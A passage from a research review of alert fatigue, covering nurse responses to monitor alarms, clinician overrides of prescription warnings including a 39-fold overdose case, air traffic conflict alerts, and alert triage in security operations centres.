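| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 |

The regression behind the modelled times assumes that exposure multiplies all response times by the same factor. From the lowest to the highest exposure, the modelled times triple in intensive care and double on the ward, although the difference between the two higher groups could be chance in both places. In the raw ward times, however, the group with the most non-actionable alarms had the shortest median, and the increase was all among the slow responses, with a tenth of alarms unanswered for more than an hour. Those long waits matter more for the catch rate than the median does.

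Alert fatigue could explain the pattern, as Bonafide and colleagues say, but so could several other factors, and their sample was too small to adjust for any of them. Nurses with sicker or more numerous patients may hear more alarms and also have less time to answer. A nurse who has checked a child five times in an hour and found a loose sensor each time has good reason to expect the same on the sixth alarm, even if the earlier ones haven't dulled her attention. Slow responses could also cause more alarms, because a loose sensor keeps setting them off until a nurse is free to fix it.

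The sample was also partly selected, because when the researchers had alarm data in advance, they first approached nurses whose patients were in the top quarter for alarms. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said this had made them respond faster. That would shorten all response times, but it wouldn't obviously create a difference between high and low exposure.

### The larger study

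The same group filmed again from July 2014 to November 2015, recording 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children on one medical unit. They analyzed the data with a statistical model that accounted for many factors together. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about 1 in 235. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, so the main ward finding from 2015 was not replicated in the larger sample.

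Other factors did affect response time. Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for nurses with more than two, a threefold gap that was larger than the one the earlier study had found on the ward between low and high alarm exposure. Nurses took 6.3 minutes when the child was alone and 11.7 when family was in the room, presumably because a parent would call for help. They took 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm from the same child had required intervention, and 10.7 if not. They responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms.

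These choices suggest that nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to matter. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary by Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the researchers worked, supports that reading. Nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond to all alarms but under one minute for the actionable ones. This is encouraging, but it rests on at most 50 alarms. Even if nurses had reached all 50 in time, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would extend to about 7%. The average could also hide one very late response.

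The study also doesn't rule out alert fatigue that builds up over years. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. Slow desensitization could explain the difference, but so could skill, if experienced nurses are better at recognising the alarms that can wait. Response times also lengthened slightly with each hour of the shift. That looks more like the vigilance decrement or ordinary tiredness than alert fatigue, since recent needless alarms had no measurable effect.

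### Responding as often as alarms are true

Laboratory experiments can vary the share of true alarms while holding everything else constant. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true. If they expected 75% to be true, they would answer about 75%. The other 10% or so answered either every alarm or none.

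Psychologists call the majority's habit probability matching. It lowers accuracy when nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. If 10% of alarms are true, someone who ignores every alarm is right 90% of the time, while someone who answers a random 10% is right only 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people also match in other kinds of choice, even when money is at stake and there is no pattern to find. Many of the matchers there agreed that always choosing the likelier option was better once someone described it to them, so matching seems to be an intuition that people can correct but often don't.

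For bedside alarms, being right most often is the wrong goal. With 10% of alarms true, a nurse should answer all of them if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless trip, and an unattended cardiac arrest is far worse than that. Matching does much worse than answering everything:

- Take 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are true. A nurse who matches answers 100 of them. If she can't tell true from false, 10 of her 100 answers go to true alarms, so her catch rate is 10%.
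- Suppose instead that her discriminability is 2, as for the reviewer in the earlier worked example, and that she answers the 100 alarms that seem most serious. She then reaches about 61 of the true alarms and makes 39 needless trips.
- If an engineer removes half of the false alarms and no true ones, 100 of the remaining 550 are true. A nurse who can't tell them apart now answers 18%, and her catch rate rises to 18% as well.

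If a person responds to alarms at a rate equal to the alarm's precision, without telling true alarms from false ones, the catch rate also equals the precision. A hospital could then raise its catch rate by removing false alarms, even if the alarms detected no more emergencies. If the person is good at telling true alarms from false ones, the catch rate still depends on precision, but it starts from a much higher level.

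Nurses don't blindly match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. If they did, even separately for each kind of alarm, the San Francisco figures would mean that they ignored two thirds of the alarms for a heart that had really stopped. The Philadelphia nurses answered alarms for lethal rhythms fastest, and an average response time of under a minute for actionable alarms would be impossible if nurses answered 1 alarm in 235 at random. Participants in an alarm experiment usually have little to go on except the alarm's record, and nobody dies if they don't respond. The laboratory result is therefore best read as what people tend to do when they have no other information. Nurses in the 2015 study were close to that position when they got phone messages that gave only a room number and the word "monitor".

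### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is quiet. False alarms mostly reduce compliance. Alarms that fail to sound in an emergency mostly reduce reliance, because people learn that silence doesn't guarantee safety and begin to check for themselves.

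A nurse shows compliance when she responds to an alarm by going to the room, and reliance when she stays with another patient because no alarm has sounded. Alarm studies nearly always measure compliance. But a change that reduces alarms also leaves more silence, and how far nurses can trust that silence depends on what the monitor can still detect. In the San Francisco units, prolonged electrical noise made the monitor suspend detection of all rhythm problems, including lethal ones, and sound a continuous warning tone. A nurse who turned off the tone and took the quiet as a good sign would be relying on a monitor that was no longer checking for these problems.

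Lower compliance also has a benefit. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots controlled a simulated aircraft while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As false alarms became more frequent, the pilots complied with the alert less and controlled the aircraft better, because they shifted attention from false alerts to flying. A nurse who leaves a doubtful alarm for ten minutes may likewise be using the time well, but a study that times only her response to the alarm will miss any benefit from the delay.

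### Where the cry-wolf effect did not appear

Air traffic control is a good place to test whether false alarms generally teach people to ignore true ones. Controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and software gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come closer than that. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five American centres. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long that took and whether the aircraft ended up too close together.

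Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. Yet where false alerts were more common, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or answer them late, and aircraft did not lose separation more often. The controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

This is good evidence because it comes from professionals working with real aircraft, and it measures what happened to true alerts rather than to alerts in general. That is closer to a catch rate than anything in the 2015 hospital study. But the evidence is limited. The variation came from only five facilities, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Roughly half of the alerts were true, compared with 1 in 100 on the Philadelphia ward. Controllers also watch the same aircraft on radar that the software does, so they often already know what an alert is about, while a nurse in the corridor can't see the patient.

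Some air traffic systems have alarms as poor as those in hospitals. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. Two true alerts are too few to measure how often controllers there respond to true ones. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en-route control were nuisance alerts, but they based this partly on how often controllers responded. Their estimate therefore can't be used to test for a cry-wolf effect, because an alert that controllers wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance.

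Hospital data from Sweden also show a small effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms in three emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. The high-severity time rose by one second for every additional 128 alarms an hour, which is about the total load in each of the two busier departments. The low-severity time rose by one second for every additional 4.8 alarms an hour, so doubling the load in a busy department would add about 25 seconds. If the relation is causal, staff seem to handle a heavier load by delaying low-severity alarms while still confirming high-severity ones quickly. However, a quick confirmation doesn't show that anyone then examined the patient.

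The 2015 study found slower responses and the other studies found almost no slowing, but these results need not conflict. People seem to discount an alarm heavily when they know little beyond its record of false alarms, and much less when they also have a severity label, a radar screen or a fresh memory of the patient.

### Deaths and what a count of them can show

Hospitals took up the problem because patients had died. In a case reported in the American press in 2010, a patient's monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators, quoted by Drew and colleagues, took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, said it had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. It named alarm fatigue as the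 most common contributing factor, and a national safety goal on alarms followed in 2014.

The count shows that failures around alarms kill people, but not how often. Hospitals report such events to the Commission voluntarily, so the true number is certainly higher, and a rise in reports after a publicity campaign doesn't necessarily mean a rise in deaths. The count also leaves out emergencies in which an alarm sounded and a nurse arrived in time, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Investigators attribute events to "alarm fatigue" afterwards, when the reports can establish that nobody came but not why. Staff who don't remember an alarm may have grown used to the sound, or they may have been too far away to hear it.

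### Fewer alarms, but what else?

The usual remedies are wider alarm limits, a delay before the alarm sounds, limits set for each patient, better electrodes and training. Delays look especially attractive because so many alarms are brief. In a Kenyan newborn unit described in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less.

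In San Francisco, a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms for fast heart rhythms, and a 30-second delay would have removed 93%. But the 12 episodes that lasted longer than 30 seconds were cardiac arrests, and the alarm for each would have sounded half a minute later. Drew and colleagues considered the 30-second delay too extreme. Some alarms can be silenced at almost no risk. Drew's hospital silenced those for a moderate ventricular rhythm that needs no treatment, and expected more than 4,000 fewer audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

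How many alarms can safely be cut depends on whether nurses match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. In the earlier example of 1,000 alarms, 100 of them true, a filter might remove half of the false alarms but also some true ones. If nurses match without being able to tell true alarms from false, the filter could remove as many as 27 of the true alarms before they caught fewer emergencies than before, because they would answer a larger share of the alarms that remained. If nurses already recognise and answer nearly all of the true alarms, as the Philadelphia figures suggest, almost every true alarm the filter removes leaves a patient without a response. The case for aggressive filtering therefore depends on matching, which field studies have mostly failed to find.

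A trial could settle the matter by measuring response to true emergencies, but few studies measure this. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine intensive care studies published from 2021 to 2025. Most were local improvement projects or observational studies. In one, adjusting heart and breathing rate limits by about 15% cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%, but in another, setting limits for each patient increased the total number of alarms. They also cite a meta-analysis that found only a small average effect on the number of alarms. The studies rarely assessed patient outcomes, and Ferreira and colleagues warn against assuming that fewer alarms make patients safer.

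A second review from 2026, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, cites earlier reviews of "intelligent" alarm systems that reported some improvement in responses to important alarms. It finds little direct evidence that alarm strategies make patients safer or help nurses notice when a patient gets worse.

Training can change how nurses respond to alarms without changing the number of alarms. After nurses in an Iranian unit received a manual, the share of alarms they handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. Handling an alarm effectively meant checking it and either dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. Nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half of the alarms. Because the study compared the same unit before and after, other changes there could have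 contributed to the improvement. Newer studies have better designs but use similar measures. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) compared 62 intensive care nurses who received a reminder with 53 who did not, assessing how they managed alarms and how fatigued they felt.

The evidence up to 2026 supports a modest and uneven fall in alarms, some improvement in how nurses handle them, and no firm conclusion about deaths or missed emergencies. Part of the reason is that actionable alarms are rare. With only 50 in 551 hours of film, a trial would need thousands of hours to detect even a large change in how many of them nurses miss. Luo, McLoone and colleagues have developed a method in which a team stages simulated alarms on working wards and measures how often and how fast staff respond. These simulated alarms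 are the hospital equivalent of seeded items, and they would let a trial compare catch rates before and after a cut in alarms without waiting for enough real emergencies.

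## Prescription warnings: severe and trivial alerts in one stream

When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software compares the drug and dose with the patient's record and with a library of rules about interactions, allergies, duplicate drugs and safe doses. If the order breaks a rule, a warning opens. A nurse can leave a bedside alarm sounding while she finishes something else, but this warning usually stays on the doctor's screen until she cancels the order, changes it, or overrides the warning. A pharmacist often checks the order next and gets warnings of his own. Prescription warnings therefore nearly always reach someone in time, and when one fails to stop a harmful order, it is usually because someone saw it and dismissed it.

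Many of the rules come from companies that have to write them for patients in general. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* notes that these companies lack the clinical details that could make an interaction acceptable for a particular patient. A doctor who plans to test a patient's blood every week may knowingly prescribe two drugs that interact, and the software will still warn her.

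### When an override is the right answer

The 49–96% range of override rates mentioned earlier comes from a 2006 review, and some later figures are close to its upper end. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction warnings for inpatients at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Physicians overrode 92.2% of them.

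Override rates can be much lower when a warning depends on facts about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that appeared between 2020 and 2024 when a doctor ordered certain common painkillers for someone whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken painkillers of this class before and about 4% when the patient had not. Emergency doctors overrode 4% and rheumatologists 57%, perhaps because rheumatologists see many patients who already use these drugs. Doctors seem willing to choose a different drug at the start but reluctant to stop one that a patient appears to tolerate.

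A doctor who overrides a warning may still follow its advice. In the Saudi hospital, physicians' most common reason for overriding was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of overrides, the physician went ahead with the drug but claimed to be following the warning. The click doesn't show whether the monitoring took place, but a hospital that counts all these overrides as ignored warnings will underestimate its software's effect.

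Many other warnings need no response. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only 1 alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned a risk that someone was already managing. A doctor who judged every warning in such a set correctly would override 91% of them, which is almost the Saudi rate. The comparison is rough because the 1 in 11 refers to drugs already on patients' medication lists, which leave out any drug whose order a doctor cancelled because of a warning.

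The same work cites research in which up to 84% of overrides were appropriate. Even when most overrides are appropriate, doctors can dismiss most of the warnings that call for action. If they override 900 of 1,000 warnings and 84% of those overrides are appropriate, the other 144 are not. Assuming all 100 accepted warnings deserved acceptance, doctors acted on only 100 of the 244 warnings that called for action, a catch rate of 41%.

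### More reminders and more repeats

Ancker and colleagues studied how acceptance changes as alerts multiply. Most of their evidence concerns clinical reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine or order a diabetes test, rather than drug warnings. Their records contained about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

If each additional reminder per visit causes the 30% drop in acceptance mentioned earlier, no matter how many reminders there already are, adding reminders eventually reduces the total number that clinicians accept. With *n* reminders per visit, the number accepted is proportional to *n* × 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.70 for one reminder, 0.98 for two, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.71 for six. The peak is at about three, and the median clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit. A clinic that doubled its reminders from three to six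 would have almost a third fewer accepted.

Repetition was separately associated with lower acceptance of reminders. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 10% lower for each additional five percentage points in a clinician's share of repeated reminders.

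Ancker and colleagues favoured overload from uninformative alerts over general workload as the explanation for alert fatigue, because clinicians with more patients and visits per year accepted reminders about as often as less busy ones. Acceptance depended on how many reminders arrived together and how many were repeats. A repeated reminder probably gives the clinician little new information, so it works much like a false alarm.

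However, their measure of workload was crude, since annual totals can't show whether a clinician was running an hour late on a particular afternoon. Reminders per visit are also hard to separate from how ill the patients are, because a patient with several diseases triggers more reminders and leaves the clinician less time for each. The 2006 review found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

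Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so acceptance had little room to fall. Its association with repetition was about as strong as for reminders, but after adjustment for other factors it could have been due to chance. Acceptance also did not reliably fall as drug warnings per visit increased. Nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings over four times as often as physicians did, though still less than 1% of the time. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Following guidelines more closely would probably mean catching more harmful orders, but having less training might only mean deferring more to the software, so the difference in acceptance doesn't show which group made better decisions.

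Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. Those who had accepted it the first time overrode 58.4% of the repeats. The 99.9% rate may not reflect fatigue, since the right response to a warning often stays the same for a given patient, and the sensible remedy is to stop repeating it. But if the patient's kidneys have begun to fail since the first override, the repeated warning may now be right, and it looks exactly like the earlier one.

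A 2011 chart review by Miller and colleagues, cited by Ancker and colleagues, provides more direct evidence about serious warnings. Expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides of interaction warnings involving warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. The alerts may not have caused the mistakes, since patients with many alerts tend to take many drugs. But the study examined inappropriate overrides rather than overrides in general, and its result is consistent with the reminder data.

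### A 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) admitted a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he should have taken a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, but he took 38.5 doses, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016).

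The error came from a unit of measurement, as Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. A pharmacist had asked the resident physician to correct an earlier order so that the dose would be 160 mg. The ordering screen defaulted to the last unit used, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The resident typed 160, meaning the whole dose, and the software multiplied it by the boy's weight. Each tablet was 160 mg, so the number of tablets equaled his weight in kilograms, and the same mistake would have given a heavier patient a larger overdose.

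The software detected the error. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Robert Wachter recounts that it showed an overdose warning to the doctor and another to the pharmacist, and that both clicked out of them. Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF whose book centers on the case, says that doctors at UCSF got 30,000 such alerts a month and pharmacists 160,000. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports from a talk by Wachter that many of these alerts had inconsequential causes and that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. A warning about 39 times the right dose therefore arrived in the same stream as warnings about trivial deviations, with nothing to set it apart.

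*Alert Fatigue*, a research summary, adds that colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". Fatigue is therefore an incomplete explanation, because a doctor can follow such advice on her first day, before she has seen enough alerts to tire of them.

Three more opportunities to stop the dose followed:

- A robot packed the tablets. A pharmacist who had to count out 38 and a half antibiotic tablets for one child might have wondered why. In Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), Wachter observes that a robot told to do something crazy "doesn't object".
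- The nurse did wonder. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes how she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then considered whether the boy might be in a research programme.
- She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the scanner confirmed the dose. But it compared the tablets with the order, so it could confirm only that the pharmacy had sent what the doctor had requested.

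The boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he swallowed them without complaint. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The dose passed five nominal checks: the doctor's warning, the pharmacist's warning, the packing, the nurse and the scan. These checks were far from independent, much like the paired baggage screeners who tended to miss the same weapons. The packing robot and the scanner treated the order as correct, so neither could have caught an error in it. Staff at this hospital had learned to distrust the computer's warnings but still trusted its confirmations. Common sense made the nurse doubt the dose, but the scan removed her doubt. She also reasoned that an order that had come so far must have passed through a robust safety system.

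The case can't show how often this happens. Wachter chose it because everything went wrong, and nobody reports how many overdose warnings the hospital's staff heeded that month. Incident reports don't reliably show the frequency either. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, Wachter cites a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology. He thinks the true share is higher, because people who record an error may not blame the software when someone ignored a correct warning after 57 others that day.

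### Separating the severe from the trivial

An obvious response to the San Francisco case is to make severe warnings look different. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose ordering systems checked for drug interactions. One sorted its warnings by severity and the other showed them alike. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

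A difference of 66 points is unlikely to be chance, but it may not be due to the labels. However many warnings the comparison includes, it has only one hospital of each kind, and the two may also differ in their patients, staff, training and other software. Acceptance of exactly 100% also needs an explanation, because people rarely do anything every time. Software that refuses to process an order until the doctor removes one of the drugs would produce that figure. If the hospital with tiers used such a block, we can learn little from the figure about whether clinicians pay more attention to a severe label. Finally, Paterno and colleagues measured compliance, which is the right outcome only if nearly all the top-tier warnings are correct.

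Other evidence suggests that severity alone has a weaker effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity warnings than moderate or low ones. The difference was similarly modest for the painkiller warnings. Doctors overrode 30% of them for patients whose genes slowed the drug's breakdown most, and 39% for those whose genes slowed it less. In both cases, clinicians may have disagreed with the severity rating or had other reasons for keeping the drug.

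There is also no consensus on how many severity levels drug interactions should have or what to call them, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions*. The US Veterans Administration uses "critical" and "significant", while another proposal has five categories. Experts consulted for the paper agreed that severity should depend on the risks and benefits of using the two drugs together, and one argued that severity should be rated higher when an easy alternative exists. These judgements leave room to move a doubtful interaction up a level, and a committee that fears blame for a missed interaction has an incentive to do so.

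The cost of this caution appears only when the promotions accumulate. Suppose 1,000 warnings include 20 about truly dangerous orders, and a hospital can choose between a narrow top tier and a crowded one:

| | Narrow top tier | Crowded top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the tier | 40 | 400 |
| Dangerous orders among them | 18 | 19 |
| Precision | 45% | 5% |
| Harmless orders in the tier | 22 | 381 |
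| Dangerous orders left in the lower tier | 2 of 960 | 1 of 600 |

The crowded tier includes one more dangerous order, but it also marks 359 more needless warnings "severe". If doctors accepted severe warnings only as often as the warnings were right, without being able to tell which were right, they would stop about 8 dangerous orders with the narrow tier and about 1 with the crowded one. Real doctors can often tell, so the difference should be smaller, but the crowded tier would still do worse. As a tier fills with doubtful warnings, its label becomes less informative, until a severe warning is hardly more credible than an unsorted one.

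Blocking the orders would prevent doctors from dismissing the warnings, but with the crowded tier it would also block 381 harmless prescriptions, some of which patients need. Staff would then have good reason to demand a way around the block, and once they had it, they could override blocks as they do ordinary warnings.

### Removing warnings

Wachter recommends going through the warnings one by one and deleting any that people always click out of, because an unnecessary alert makes them less likely to pay attention to the next necessary one. That effect is plausible, but his own case shows a flaw in the deletion rule. Staff at his hospital were presumably clicking out of nearly all dose warnings before the boy arrived, so deleting dose warnings on those grounds would also have removed the correct warning about the boy's dose.

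A long run of overrides also doesn't prove that a warning can be safely removed. If expert reviewers examined 300 overrides of one warning and found every one justified, up to 1% of the orders that trigger it could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. That risk may be acceptable for an interaction that causes a rash, but not for an overdose that can kill. For overdoses, it is better to split the rule so that small excesses pass without a warning and a tenfold excess triggers a separate one.

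Hospitals that remove warnings tend to judge the result by the override rate, which can improve without any change in behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital switched off irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and accept 70. If the hospital deletes 500 that they would have overridden anyway, they override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. They benefit from 500 fewer interruptions, but they catch no more problems than before.

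*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) used the same kind of outcome, comparing medication alerts and their acceptance at an urban medical center in the five months before and after a change to the severity threshold. These measures don't show whether patients were harmed by interactions that no longer triggered alerts.

More recent proposals try to be more selective about which warnings to hide. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for allergy warnings about drugs that the patient has tolerated, according to their own record. Other systems use machine learning to predict how each prescriber will respond and suppress warnings accordingly. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, reports that tiering and this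 kind of suppression have each shown feasibility in single-site studies. Feasibility is a low standard for a safety measure, because it shows that a hospital can run the filter but not how many harmful orders would go through without a warning.

One kind of filter relies on evidence about the patient, a record of tolerance, while the other relies on doctors' past overrides, which may have been wrong. A program that learns from overrides will learn the doctors' mistakes along with their good judgement, and it can still appear very accurate. In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, a filter that hid every drug warning would have predicted the clinicians' decisions correctly more than 99% of the time.

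Hospitals can measure the harm from overridden alerts. AHRQ PSNet summarises an investigation that reviewed all antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts at a hospital. In many cases an overdose had reached the patient and led to symptoms. The investigators used these outcomes, rather than doctors' responses to the alerts, to decide which alerts to refine and which to drop. A hospital could test a new filter in the same way by logging every warning the filter hides and checking those orders against the doses patients received.

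## Security operations centres: false alerts, risk scores, grouping and suppression

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. Detection software raises an alert when activity matches any of thousands of rules. Junior analysts look at the alerts first, close those that seem harmless and escalate the rest to senior colleagues. Unlike a prescription warning, a security alert doesn't block anyone's screen, so when too many arrive, some stay unopened.

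Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured alert volume at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a team of nine protects thousands of servers. The center's network monitor raised an average of 134,738 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and 24,965 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. In the later period, software handled 45% of the alerts, for instance by blocking the sender. That left about 13,800 a day, or more than 1,500 for each team member if all nine worked every day.

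Of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period, about 0.01% came from successful attacks, 27% from failed attacks and 49% from legitimate activity. The other 24% had no clear cause. Some of these may have come from successful attacks that the team missed, so the actual share from successful attacks could be higher than 0.01%. If failed attacks also count as harmful, more than a quarter of the alerts were true.

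Successful attacks were even rarer than the alert count suggests. One break-in in November 2021 raised 1,101 alerts, and Yang and colleagues counted only 1,114 for all successful attacks in the period, so nearly all the true alerts seem to have come from a single morning. The first alert appeared at 3:44, within minutes of the break-in, but no analyst recognised the attack until 7:11. The centre operates around the clock, with fewer staff at night. In its records, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during working hours.

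The network monitor could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, so more careful reading of its alerts would not have caught those four.

### False alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. One lead analyst told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Other interviewees distinguished two kinds of needless alert. In a false alarm, the software reports a security event that didn't happen. In a benign trigger, the software correctly finds what its rule describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule may detect an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers. The interviewees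 gave perceptions rather than counts, but these fit the 49% share of legitimate activity in Illinois.

False alarms and benign triggers call for different remedies. Better rules can prevent false alarms, but the software can't distinguish a benign trigger from an attack, so an analyst has to know the organisation to dismiss it. One interviewee's team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Dismissing benign triggers is harder for outside contractors, because clients may not share network diagrams or logs. Contractors also fear looking incompetent or paying fines, which encourages them to report anything suspicious. In signal detection terms, they use a lenient criterion, whereas rare targets usually lead people to use a strict one.

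Security teams may fail to act on an alert even when it is correct and has been escalated. Alahmadi and colleagues report that during the 2013 theft of customer data from the American retailer Target, software detected the malware and a team in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where the team took no action. They suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alert.

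### What false alerts do to analysts' decisions

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of false alerts. They recruited volunteers through computing courses, mailing lists and the IT security office at a university in North Carolina, and analysed the results of 51. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alerts about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Either an attack or a private network connection that disguises the user's location can cause this. The researchers gave volunteers a guide to the warning signs but did not tell them how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were right.

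| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 25 | 26 |
| True alerts shown to each | 25 | 7 |
| Mean catch rate | 78% | 69% |
| Median catch rate | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median time for the task (minutes) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The difference in catch rates could be due to chance (*p* = 0.098). With only seven true alerts, each one a volunteer missed lowered their catch rate by 14 percentage points, so a real decline could easily have gone undetected. Everyone in a group also saw the same alerts, and the seven may have been easier or harder than the other group's 25.

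The averages Layman and Roden report imply that volunteers wrongly escalated about 28% of false alerts in the 50% group and 23% in the 86% group, so the false-alarm rate didn't rise. Layman and Roden interpret the large fall in precision as a decline in the analysts' performance, but precision would still have dropped to about 0.31 if the 86% group had judged alerts exactly as the other group did, because it saw more false alerts and fewer true ones. Axelsson made the same base-rate argument about software.

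The different mix of true and false alerts may also explain the extra time. Volunteers averaged 15.6 seconds per alert in one group and 21.4 in the other. If a false alert took about 24 seconds to rule out and a true one about 8 to recognise, the mix would account for the whole gap. Layman and Roden say that comparing the times for true and false alerts would need further analysis.

Layman and Roden contrast their result with a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Layman and Roden suggest that catch rates may fall only when true alerts are very rare, which would fit the low-prevalence effect. If so, an experiment with 14% true alerts is weak evidence about a centre where 0.01% are true. A session of less than an hour also can't show the effect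 of months of needless alerts.

An older experiment comes closer to testing the effect of past exposure. As Layman and Roden describe it, Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained people on alerts of which either 52% or 12% were threats, then tested both groups on a set with 32%. Those who had trained on fewer threats caught fewer threats in the test and raised more false alarms. Alert fatigue should make people escalate fewer alerts of both kinds, so this group looks more like it was worse at telling threats from harmless alerts. They may have seen too few examples to learn what an attack looks like.

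### Injecting attacks to measure the catch rate

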